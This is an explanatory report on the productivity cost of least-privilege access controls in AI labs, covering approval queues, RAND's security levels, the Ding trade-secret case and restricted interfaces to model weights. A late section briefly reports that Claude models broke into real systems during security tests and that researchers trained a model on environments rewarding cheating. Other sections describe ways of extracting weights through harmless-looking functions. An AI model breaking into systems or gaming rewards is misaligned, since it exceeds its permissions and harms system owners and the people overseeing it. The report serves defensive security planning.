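# What least-privilege access controls cost in machine learning research, and whether they can be made cheap

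## What access controls ask of people in an AI lab

Access controls are the rules and software that determine which people and programs in an organisation may read, change or copy a given resource. AI developers apply them to their models, the computers that train those models and unpublished research, because a thief, a saboteur or a mistake can do more harm when access is broad. The controls also take time from the people who build and repair these systems, since anyone who lacks a permission has to find out which one they need, ask for it and wait. People who work on AI security disagree about how much time this takes and how much of it better tools could save.

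Most of these controls apply the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its current task needs. The usual alternative is standing access, which stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Standing access is convenient, but it accumulates, so an engineer who has moved between four projects may still hold the permissions of all four. To reduce standing access, a lab can grant just-in-time access, which is given on request for a limited period. For the most sensitive actions, it can also require two-party authorisation, meaning that a second person must approve the action. Someone may need to act when no approver is available, such as when a training run fails overnight, so these systems normally include emergency access, a logged override often called break-glass access.

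### Weights, checkpoints and clusters

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step while processing a very large body of text, code and images. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model if they also know its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The architecture is far less information, and an engineer could memorise it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), explains why the weights are such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief would pay only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens on the estimate RAND used (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most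 capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Training a large model can take months, and hardware fails along the way, so the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If a machine breaks, the run can resume from the latest checkpoint. Researchers also test checkpoints, compare them, and train them further for special purposes. A checkpoint from late in a run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a lab may hold many of them.

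Training happens on a cluster, a large group of connected computers that work as one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) in a trade-secrets case describes Google's. Each custom machine holds several of Google's own AI chips, each rack holds several machines, and links between the racks join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A layer of software called the Cluster Management System ranks the waiting jobs and assigns them to hardware. Anyone who can alter software at that level can slow, spoil or stop other people's work, so permission to change things matters here as much as permission to read them.

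### A researcher's week

Labs organize their work differently, but a simple project involves most of the important permissions. For example, a researcher might want to test whether a change in the training data makes a model better at arithmetic. She writes a configuration file and submits a job to the cluster. For the job to start, her account needs a share of the chips, permission to read the dataset and somewhere to write the results.

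The job crashes after twenty minutes. She reads the logs, some of which may be on machines that another team manages. The cause is an old version of a software library, so she downloads a newer one from the public internet. The next run works. She loads several of its checkpoints, along with one from the lab's main model for comparison, and runs a set of test questions on each. Then she posts the charts to her team and sends a colleague the location of the files, which the colleague needs permission to open.

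Each step is small, and she may repeat the loop many times in a week. She hardly notices permissions when she has broad standing access, but under strict least privilege any step can require her to request access.

### One request through OpenAI's system

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) outlines how the company secured its research supercomputers. OpenAI said it expected these arrangements to change, but the outline is detailed enough to follow a request from start to finish.

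Suppose the researcher needs a checkpoint of an unreleased model that belongs to another team. She opens AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to handle internal permissions, and searches for the storage that holds the file. GPT-4 then suggests roles, which are named bundles of permissions, that would give her access. OpenAI added GPT-4 to steer people towards specific roles and away from broad ones that grant too much. GPT-4 can suggest the wrong role, so the person making the request checks the suggestion, and the approvers may catch an error later.

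AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Policies can be flexible or stringent. Storage that contains model weights has a stringent policy, which requires what OpenAI calls multi-party approval, a form of two-party authorisation. The approval wait is the time between her request and their answer. Once they agree, she still has to log in through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and reach the storage over a private link that reduces its exposure to the internet. After a set period, the grant expires and her account returns to an unprivileged state unless she renews.

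Her job then runs behind an outbound allowlist, a network rule that blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. OpenAI used private connections wherever it could, partly to keep the list short. The rule makes it hard to send a stolen checkpoint anywhere, but it also stops a harmless job that tries to fetch a library from an unlisted site.

Engineers who maintained the cluster faced similar rules. More than one person had to approve code before it was merged into the branch from which OpenAI deployed its infrastructure. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so a quick fix made by hand might not last. OpenAI wrote that research can require rapid changes to infrastructure, and that in some cases "it is vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls", meaning other safeguards to make up for the missing one. The outline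 is good evidence of what the controls were. But it gives no figures for how long approvals took, how often approvers refused or how many exceptions OpenAI allowed, so it is poor evidence of how much the controls burdened staff.

Later disclosures are less detailed, and some came through the press. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. The report relied on unnamed people close to the company. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* listed more measures from the same report: fingerprint scanners, computers that are never connected to the internet, and "information tenting", a policy that sharply limits which employees may see sensitive algorithms or discuss projects in shared spaces. Each tent is a compartment, and only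 the people and systems inside it have access to its secrets.

OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an undated job advertisement, also mentions AccessManager. The new manager is to extend the service to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), make routine access automatic, and replace "broad standing privilege" with access graded by risk. The last aim suggests that some people or programs still had broad standing access when OpenAI wrote the advertisement. The advertisement lists "less friction for legitimate work" as a measure of success, so OpenAI treats the friction as a real problem and expects engineering to reduce it.

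### What the controls protect against

An employee with access may steal weights or research secrets, and an outsider who takes over that employee's account gets the same access. Broad write access also makes sabotage easier and increases the damage from ordinary mistakes, such as running a deletion command in the wrong folder.

At least one case of insider theft is well documented. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, Google restricted the documents he took to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account in about a year. Google logged file transfers from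 its network, but it found these uploads only in late December 2023, when it searched Ding's history after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the trial judge upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of one year in prison minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former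 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Google limited access to the files by job, but the limit failed because Ding's job gave him a reason to have them. An outbound allowlist might not have stopped him either, since he sent the files to Google's own cloud service. A stricter form of least privilege, in which he could open each document only while a task required it, would probably have left him less to take, but every honest colleague would have had to make the same access requests. Ding took material about chips and software, not model weights, and a single prosecution doesn't show how common such theft is.

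### RAND's five security levels

How tight the controls need to be depends on whom a lab wants to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights and proposed five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can likely thwart | Examples of what the level adds |
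|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones making wholly untargeted attacks | Least privilege; multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists, making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder; multi-party authorisation |
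| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave it |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND made a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart such operations. It also described its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a formal standard.

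RAND's security scale includes least privilege from its lowest level. Hardly anyone in the field argues for dropping it, but people disagree about how finely to apply it and how much approval to require. The scale accounts for insiders only from SL3, though RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, RAND recommends using interfaces that make the weights harder to copy and authorising fewer people to access them.

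The burden on staff grows at the higher security levels. RAND judges that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a standard for data centres at that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The original scale covers only model weights, though RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it to research secrets.

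### The disagreement over cost

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that seemed likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of their benefits and drawbacks varied widely. For example, some experts considered limits on the rate at which data can leave a system with access to the weights an extremely useful protection that legitimate users would scarcely notice, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. RAND did not test these informed judgements by measuring anyone's output.

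Some of the people working on the higher security levels write as if good design could reduce the loss of productivity. Thiergart and colleagues call for standards that are "productivity-optimised", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* makes maintaining productivity part of reaching SL5. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter research environments, which the company imposed anyway. A lab with less money or closer rivals might not impose them.

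There is very little published evidence on how AI research output differs under looser and stricter access rules. Most of the available evidence comes from software teams, large technology firms, banks, hospitals, nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies, whose work only partly resembles model training. Anyone judging how much these controls delay AI research has to rely on that evidence. The delay may be small and mostly fixable, large but worth accepting for the protection, or so large that competing labs will eventually drop the controls.

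## How an access restriction turns into lost time

An access restriction costs time mainly when someone has to ask for a permission, wait for the answer and then pick up the work again. A simple model puts a number on this:

**Hours lost per person per week = requests × share needing manual approval × (approval wait × share of the wait that blocks work + time to resume the task)**

A request that software grants at once takes almost no time, so the model includes only requests that a person has to approve. It also excludes the part of the wait that the researcher spends on other useful work. The last term is the time she needs to remember where she left off.

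In a hypothetical lab, 500 researchers each make four access requests a week, and 20% of those need manual approval. An answer takes three hours. The researcher loses half of that time and another 15 minutes getting back into the task, for a total of 1.75 hours per manual request. She makes an average of 0.8 manual requests a week, so she loses 1.4 hours, or 3.5% of a 40-hour week. Across the lab, that adds up to 700 hours a week, the working time of 17.5 full-time staff.

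If software could safely decide enough of the requests to cut the manual share to 5%, the loss would drop to about 0.9% of the week. Halving the wait would help less, reducing the loss from 1.4 hours to 0.8. If the researchers had nothing else to do while they waited, the loss would rise to 2.6 hours. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much of the wait blocks work, which is hard to measure because an access log records when a request was made and answered but not what the person did in between.

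The average also doesn't show how much requests differ. Sinclair and Smith write in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that a missing permission may only delay a purchase order in one business, but can lose an investment bank a deal or lead to a patient's death in an emergency room.

### Where the requests come from

People make requests when their permissions don't match their work. Someone with fewer permissions than their work needs has under-access, and someone with more has over-access. Some of the most detailed evidence on both comes from field research at banks, reported in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007). Some of the researchers spent three weeks inside an investment bank's security group.

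A bank was finishing a review of who could use the applications covered by U.S. financial reporting law. Employees first gave up permissions they thought they didn't need, and then their managers checked the rest. The employees' own choices cut their access to applications by 15%, and by the end most people had lost 30–50% of their permissions. Many then found they couldn't do their jobs. Some had not recognised a permission from its description, or had not known that the green button they clicked every day launched an application on the list. Others had given up an application without realising that a second one depended on it. Similarly, a training job that reads a dataset, a shared library and another team's configuration file could fail if a researcher gave up access to one of them without realising the job needed it.

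Jobs also change faster than permissions. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure. In another group, 158 people changed positions within weeks. The reviewers had to work from a snapshot of the permissions, because otherwise they would have spent all their time updating it.

Giving people more access than they need is the easy way to avoid access requests. A new or transferred employee would often ask for the same permissions as whoever had the most in the department, and people rarely lost permissions when they moved on. Sinclair and colleagues heard of cases in which 50–90% of the people with access to a particular data store also had old access that they no longer needed. Their wording supports this figure only for certain data stores, but Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, gives it as an estimate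 for employees of large organisations in general, and Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* applies it to the employees of an investment bank.

The problem extends beyond banks. Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, studied 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and judged current practice "dysfunctional at best". These studies are good evidence that permissions gradually stop matching the work people do, and of how that happens, but they don't measure how many hours people lose as a result.

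### Why waits grow suddenly

An approver may need only ten minutes to decide a request, but the request first has to wait behind the others. For a single approver, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

**W = 1/(μ − λ)**

Here μ is the number of requests the approver can decide per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and W is in hours. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that decision times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that λ is less than μ.

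If an approver can make six decisions an hour and three requests arrive each hour, requesters wait an average of 20 minutes for an answer. The average wait is one hour at five requests an hour and two hours at 5.5, so that last 10% rise in requests doubles it. This happens because the approver can't use quiet periods to decide requests that haven't arrived yet. She needs spare time to clear requests that arrive together, and at 5.5 an hour only 8% of her time is spare.

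People wait longer for access when the approver is always busy, even if that looks like an efficient use of the approver's time. If a second, equally fast approver shared the queue, the two-hour wait would fall to about 13 minutes, though each approver would have nothing to approve for more than half the day.

The 500 researchers in the example make 400 manual requests a week, or ten per working hour. One approver could not keep up, but two sharing a queue would answer in about 33 minutes. If only 5% of requests needed manual approval, a single approver would answer in about 17 minutes. Automatic approval therefore also shortens the wait for requests that still need a person, unless those requests are harder and take longer to decide.

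Real waits can be much longer than these, since most approvers have other work and look at requests between meetings. A lab also splits approvals among the owners of many resources, so one owner can have a long queue while another has none. A request may also need more than one approval. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators who managed access to file systems or physical spaces for *Real life challenges in access-control management* (2009), and found that the people who set the policy were not the people who put it into effect. A request that passes from one to the other can wait in two queues.

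### Getting back to the task

The 15 minutes in the example come from an older study of software companies, in which developers typically needed that long to recover from an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber cite that study in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, where they also analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. They counted a new session whenever a programmer had been inactive for at least 15 minutes, and measured the time to the first edit. In sessions with any editing, programmers made an edit within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. Not all of that delay is lost time, since reading code and looking for a bug are part of the job.

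The time to resume also depends on the task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for work on architecture or security. Developers in *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) described building a mental picture of the task that an interruption could destroy. One found this worst while still working out what to change, and another didn't necessarily mind interruptions once it was clear how to proceed. Researchers may often discover a missing permission early in a task, when they first try to open the data. If they needed 45 minutes to resume instead of 15, the loss in the example would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 hours a week.

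*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reported observations of office workers. When they returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, having worked on about two other things in between. Productivity articles often cite 23 minutes as the time people need to refocus after an interruption, but that counts the other work as lost time.

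People can work faster when others interrupt them. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 48 people, most of them German students, played a human resources manager and answered batches of emails. A batch took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with regular interruptions, not counting the interruptions themselves. Interrupted participants made no more errors, but they wrote somewhat shorter messages and reported more stress (9.1 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions).

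Answering simple emails takes much less concentration than debugging a model, and the participants could return to their emails immediately, while a researcher without a permission can't resume the blocked task. But the experiment suggests that people may make up some of the lost time by working faster, at least briefly. The model of lost time leaves out this effect, so it may overstate the loss for routine tasks.

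### Fewer experiments in the same month

A project can also fall behind when nobody is idle. Suppose an experiment runs for 24 hours, and the researcher waits four hours for an approval before each new run. She can read papers or write code in the meantime, so she may lose little working time. But each cycle takes 28 hours, so she completes 24 runs in four weeks instead of 28, a drop of 14%. The drop is larger for shorter experiments. If each run took one hour, the same wait would reduce the number of runs she completes by 80%.

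If she asks for the next approval while the current run is still going, she gets the answer before she needs it and loses no runs. This works only when she knows in advance what she will need. She can't know that when which checkpoint she should examine next depends on the results, or when a training run fails without warning and leaves expensive chips idle.

### Costs outside the formula

Approvers spend time too. At ten minutes each, the 400 manual requests in the example take 67 hours a week, which is the work of about 1.7 full-time staff. The total is higher if each request interrupts other work.

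A lab also has to build and maintain its access controls. At one very large retail bank that Sinclair and colleagues visited, a team had spent two years defining 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications, and the bank expected the continuing reviews to take significant effort. A team at another firm estimated that it would need more simple roles than it had employees, in which case the roles would only have added complexity.

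For the illustrative lab, suppose that five engineers build the system in two years and that it lasts five years. That averages out to two full-time staff a year. The version that approves more requests automatically might cost twice as much to build. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each full-time employee, the totals are:

| Yearly cost, in full-time staff | 20% of requests need manual approval | 5% need manual approval |
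|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers' lost time | 17.5 | 4.4 |
| Approvers' time | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Building the system | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 21.2 | 8.8 |
| Total in dollars | $10.6 million | $4.4 million |

The table leaves out work that people never attempt because getting access seems like too much trouble. Such work produces no request, so it doesn't appear in an access log. *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) found some of this unattempted work at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 24 hours, 25 employees wrote down every time they had to prove their identity, for example with a password or a badge. (*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) reports 23 participants in its diary study.) The employees recorded an average of 23 such events each, and the true number was probably higher, since many recorded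 nothing outside work.

If each event took 20 seconds, all 23 would take less than eight minutes. But having to repeat them so often frustrated the employees, especially on computers that locked after 15 minutes. Some gave up extra activities, such as additional work from home, because logging in seemed like more effort than the activity was worth. Security researchers call the limited effort that people will put into following security rules a "compliance budget".

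A diary kept by a few people at one agency shows that even a small obstacle can put people off optional work, though it can't show how much output was lost. A researcher, for example, might skip an extra comparison because the data belongs to another team, and nobody would know whether the comparison would have turned up anything.

### When a control pays for itself

A control is worth having if it costs less per year than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

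**annual cost < reduction in the yearly probability of a loss × size of the loss**

Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the illustrative lab $1 billion. The system with 20% manual approval costs $10.6 million a year, so to justify its cost it has to cut the yearly probability of theft by at least 1.06 percentage points, for example from 3% to 1.94%. The cheaper system has to cut it by only 0.44 points. The stricter system's extra manual approvals cost another $6.2 million a year, so they have to cut the probability by a further 0.62 points to be worth adding. The stricter system could be worth its cost compared with having no control at all and still be a worse choice than the cheaper one.

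Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of a rare event, so the test is more useful for working out what a security team would have to believe to justify the stricter system. Here, the team would have to believe that the system prevents about one theft for every 95 years of operation.

Salaries may understate the cost of the delays. A lab racing its competitors may value a month of progress at far more than a month of pay, and valuing researchers' time more highly makes every control harder to justify.

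A lab's own calculation leaves out the harm that a theft does to everyone else. Suppose thieves use the stolen model for cyberattacks that cost other people $9 billion, on top of the lab's own $1 billion loss, and the stricter system cuts the probability of theft by half a percentage point. The lab pays $10.6 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so it has a financial reason to drop the system, even though the system saves other people an expected $45 million a year.

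### Access first, audit later

A company can avoid most approval waits by letting employees extend their own access and checking afterwards. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) analyses this idea with game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the results depend on one another's choices. In the paper's scheme, each employee starts with basic access and can "escalate", or take more, without asking anyone. The company later audits escalations and penalises abuse. The scheme works much like emergency access, except that employees can use it when there is no emergency.

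The incentives are meant to make honest use the best choice even for a selfish employee. As a much simplified example, suppose an employee could gain $1,000 by misusing some data and the firm audits one escalation in 20. If every audit detects misuse, a penalty above $20,000 makes the expected loss larger than the gain. But a heavy penalty can also frighten honest employees, who may do without the data because they worry that an auditor will misjudge them, and the firm then has under-access again. Schneier describes a milder approach at Intel, which issued "speeding tickets" to violators, and mentions rewards for people who follow the rules.

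Zhao and Johnson found that a policy combining escalation, audits and incentives can limit both over-access and under-access. The result is theoretical, and a real firm would need auditors who can tell misuse from unusual but legitimate work. The savings could still be large. If researchers in the illustrative lab could escalate in 300 of the 400 weekly cases that now need manual approval, they would save 525 hours a week. At 20 minutes per audit, checking one escalation in ten would take ten hours a week, and checking all of them would take 100.

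However, an audit comes too late to stop a theft. Google found Linwei Ding's uploads only about 19 months after he began copying its files. A penalty can't bring back a copied file, and it may not deter someone planning to leave the country. Tuck School of Business reports that Zhao and Johnson advise against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information. In an AI lab, escalation would suit experiment logs and ordinary datasets much better than model weights.

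## How many staff need direct access to model weights

A lab has to control access to its weights in advance, but if most staff don't need the weights, it can do this without making hundreds of people wait for approvals. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the director of the centre that produced RAND's report on weight security. Nevo pointed out that everyone who uses a commercial chatbot already has a kind of access to its weights, through an interface that only lets them run the model, and argued that labs need similarly restricted interfaces for their own staff.

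### Four kinds of access

"Access to the weights" can mean any of these:

- Copying access: a person can read the file that contains the weights and save a copy elsewhere.
- Open-code access: a person can run any program she likes on a machine that has the weights loaded.
- Reviewed-job access: a person can start programs that load the weights, but only programs that a security team has checked. She chooses the data and the settings.
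- Query access: a person can send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

Open-code access is as dangerous as copying access unless something restricts what the program can send out, because one line of code can write the weights to a results folder. RAND allows open code at SL3, the level meant to stop insiders and criminal groups, if either a server runs the researcher's program and limits how much output she gets back, or she works in a secured room on computers with no outside connection. In the room she can look at as much output as she wants but can't carry a storage device in or out.

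Reviewed jobs are safer, but reviewers have to look for more than code that copies the weights file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but can be called repeatedly until someone has the whole model. Similarly, if a program lets users supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's outputs during training), an engineer can write one whose result reveals the weights.

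Query access exposes the least, but it may still expose something. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that some experts expected reconstructing a whole model from its outputs to be trivial, while others thought it mathematically impossible. The best argument against reconstruction is that nobody can infer ten trillion bits of information from a billion bits of output. Nevo replied that a thief may not need every bit, and that someone inside the company network could send queries much faster than a customer, perhaps with less monitoring.

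### What each job needs

RAND judged that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. The table matches the main jobs in a lab to the four kinds of access, based on what the work usually involves rather than on a survey of staff. Labs divide the work differently.

| Job | Access that covers most of the work | What a restricted interface has to offer |
|---|---|---|
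| Pretraining | Reviewed jobs, plus open code on small models | Training measurements, restarts, central storage of checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning | Reviewed jobs | Fixed training routines with a free choice of data and settings |
| Interpretability | Open code with limited output | Activations, gradients, ways to alter activations during a run |
| Inference engineering | Open code on dummy weights, reviewed jobs on real ones | Measurements of speed and accuracy |
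| Numerical debugging | Open code with limited output | Statistics for each layer, small samples of raw values |
| Evaluation | Queries | A choice of checkpoints, probabilities for each output token |
| Red-teaming | Queries, sometimes reviewed jobs | Gradients for the inputs, versions without safeguards |

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the training program reads and changes the weights at every step, while researchers mostly watch measurements such as the loss. But researchers also keep rewriting the program. They can try most new ideas on small models, whose weights are worth much less to a thief, and send only the successful changes through review before a large run. Some problems appear only at full size, and to work on those, researchers need either quick reviews or permission to run unreviewed code with limited output.

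A fixed routine can fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose, by taking a researcher's dataset, updating the weights on the server and storing the new checkpoint centrally. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, the scoring code usually needs only the model's output, so it can run on a separate machine.

RAND also proposes a more flexible interface with two functions. One accepts inputs in numerical form and returns the results of the model's last layer. The other accepts gradients for the last layer, which measure how a small change in each result would affect the loss, and returns the gradients for the inputs. A researcher could use these functions to train components attached to either end of the model. She would still need a new reviewed routine if she invented a new way of updating the weights inside it.

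Red-teamers look for ways to make a model misbehave, mostly by querying it. Some of their attacks use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and RAND's second function would supply the gradients. Red-teamers and evaluators may also need a version of the model without safeguards, but they can query that version too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test unreleased models for hacking ability to run their tests in a sealed environment. By default, the environment connects only to the model's API, the interface through which software sends queries. These testers can therefore work with reduced safeguards without having the weight file.

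Inference engineers make a finished model run faster and more cheaply. They can do much of this with random numbers in place of the weights, because a computer takes about the same time to multiply two large tables of numbers whatever the numbers are. When they compress the weights, for example from 16 bits each to four, they have to check that the real model still answers well, but a reviewed job can run that check and return a score. Somebody also has to copy the weights when the lab opens a new data centre or needs more copies for its customers, but a few infrastructure staff can do that.

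Numerical debugging is harder to restrict. If numbers grow too large for the hardware to represent during a training run, an engineer has to find where the overflow started. She may begin with summary statistics and then want raw values from a layer she couldn't have named in advance. Open code with limited output suits this work in principle. But RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives users full access to the weights, which none of RAND's permitted interfaces allow. A lab would have to adapt or replace tools its engineers already know.

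### Safety research through a narrow interface

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. Nevo reports that some people claim parts of this research need free access to a large share of the weights, while others dispute this. Employees also complained to Nevo's team about the idea of using only predefined code (Rodriguez and Harris).

A researcher exploring a model often doesn't know which measurement she wants next until she has seen the last one. If a reviewer had to approve every new measurement, she might make two a day instead of 20. A lab that slows down its safety researchers to protect the weights may also understand its own models less well, which is a different danger.

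Limits on output cause another problem, because a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input, take up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte activations per layer for each token, the activations for one token total 2 MB. RAND suggests, as an example, a limit of 1 GB of output a month for each approved researcher, which would hold the activations for 500 tokens, or about a page of text.

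But most of this data doesn't have to leave the server. The researcher's program can analyse the activations there and return only the result. For example, she might train a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to detect whether the model is treating a statement as false. In the hypothetical model, a probe for one layer contains about 10,000 numbers and takes up 20 KB. Nevo made a similar point about charts. An image uses a lot of the allowance, but the server could send just the data points and let the researcher's computer draw the chart.

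The tasks in one recent safety investigation need different kinds of access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. To find out why, its researchers are rerunning the models with small changes to the test environment, which takes little more than query access. They are also using interpretability methods to inspect the models' internal states, which requires at least access to activations. In a related experiment, they trained a large model on 80 training environments known to reward cheating. They could probably have done this through a fixed training routine, since the experiment depended on the choice of environments. Anthropic doesn't say what access the researchers had.

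Some work remains, such as tracing connections through the weights themselves or developing a method that nobody has reviewed yet. Researchers can develop some methods on models with public weights and then submit them for approval, but this doesn't help with behaviour that appears only in the strongest models. For the rest, RAND recommends the secured room, and at SL5 it expects at least some interpretability research to move onto a completely isolated network. RAND says the room costs more than the other options and is harder to scale. Researchers inside can't download software libraries as they need them or send charts to colleagues.

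The objection is a good reason to give some safety researchers open-code access, but they can study the weights without copying access.

Outside evaluators may also want more than query access to models. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, mentions a commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access to models and internal information than external evaluators typically have. At SL4, RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights or to the protected systems that hold them. A lab could meet both the commitment and RAND's rule by giving evaluators activations and internal documents, but not if the evaluators insisted on running their own code on the systems that hold the weights.

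### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose that each person with copying access has the same probability p of stealing or leaking the weights in a year, and that n people have access. If their actions are independent, the probability of at least one theft or leak is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

One person leaves the weights alone with probability 1 − p, so all n people do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The formula subtracts that from one. If p is 0.1%, it gives:

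| People with copying access | Probability of at least one theft or leak in a year |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The 0.1% is only an assumption. Nevo was more pessimistic in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, and doubted that any chief executive could be even 98% confident in each of 50 employees. Even at 98%, if all 50 could read the weights, the chance that none of them would leak them would be only about 36%. Nevo's figure doesn't refer to a particular period, but it makes the risk per person 20 times as high, which raises the chance of at least one leak among 50 people from 5% to 64%. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing headcounts than for predicting theft.

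Some of the risk comes from loyal employees. A hacker may take over an employee's account, and RAND points out that a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can hide who he works for. If an employee thinks her lab should be more open, the recruiter can pretend to represent a cause that wants openness too.

Many employees can become riskier at once, so their risks are not independent. A round of layoffs can anger hundreds of people, and one software flaw can expose everyone who uses the same type of laptop. Suppose that nine years in ten carry no risk, but in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of leaking the weights. The average is still 0.1% per person per year. With 1,000 people, a leak is almost certain in a bad year, so the overall probability is about 10% a year, rather than the 63% for independent risks. With 50 people it is about 4%. Reducing the number from 1,000 to 50 therefore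 cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5, compared with 13 if the risks were independent.

Attackers also choose their targets. If only 50 people can copy the weights, a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on those 50, which raises p as n falls. But the lab may find it easier to vet and protect 50 people than 1,000, which would lower p. Cutting the list by 95% should reduce risk substantially, but probably by less than the table suggests.

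### The limits RAND recommends

At SL1, RAND recommends giving access only to the relevant subgroups of employees. At SL2, the authorised people still include "the full relevant development team", and researchers may make extra copies on other servers if every copy has the same protections. RAND sets no maximum number of people at either level.

RAND gives its numbers at SL3, where it recommends limiting "output-limited arbitrary access" to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. It doesn't say whether the same person can belong to more than one group, so the combined limit could be anywhere from 100 to 170 people. At this level, the lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for themselves. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security,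 have to approve each copy.

RAND also says that nobody should have persistent access and that security staff should review sensitive actions in advance, which it acknowledges "may introduce a significant delay". A lab could therefore meet the headcount limits and still lose a lot of time if the people with access had to wait for a review whenever they used it.

RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people a lab should authorise to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts that number drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thinks restricted interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as access. A lab that let 20 people copy the weights and 500 run reviewed jobs on them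 could satisfy both camps.

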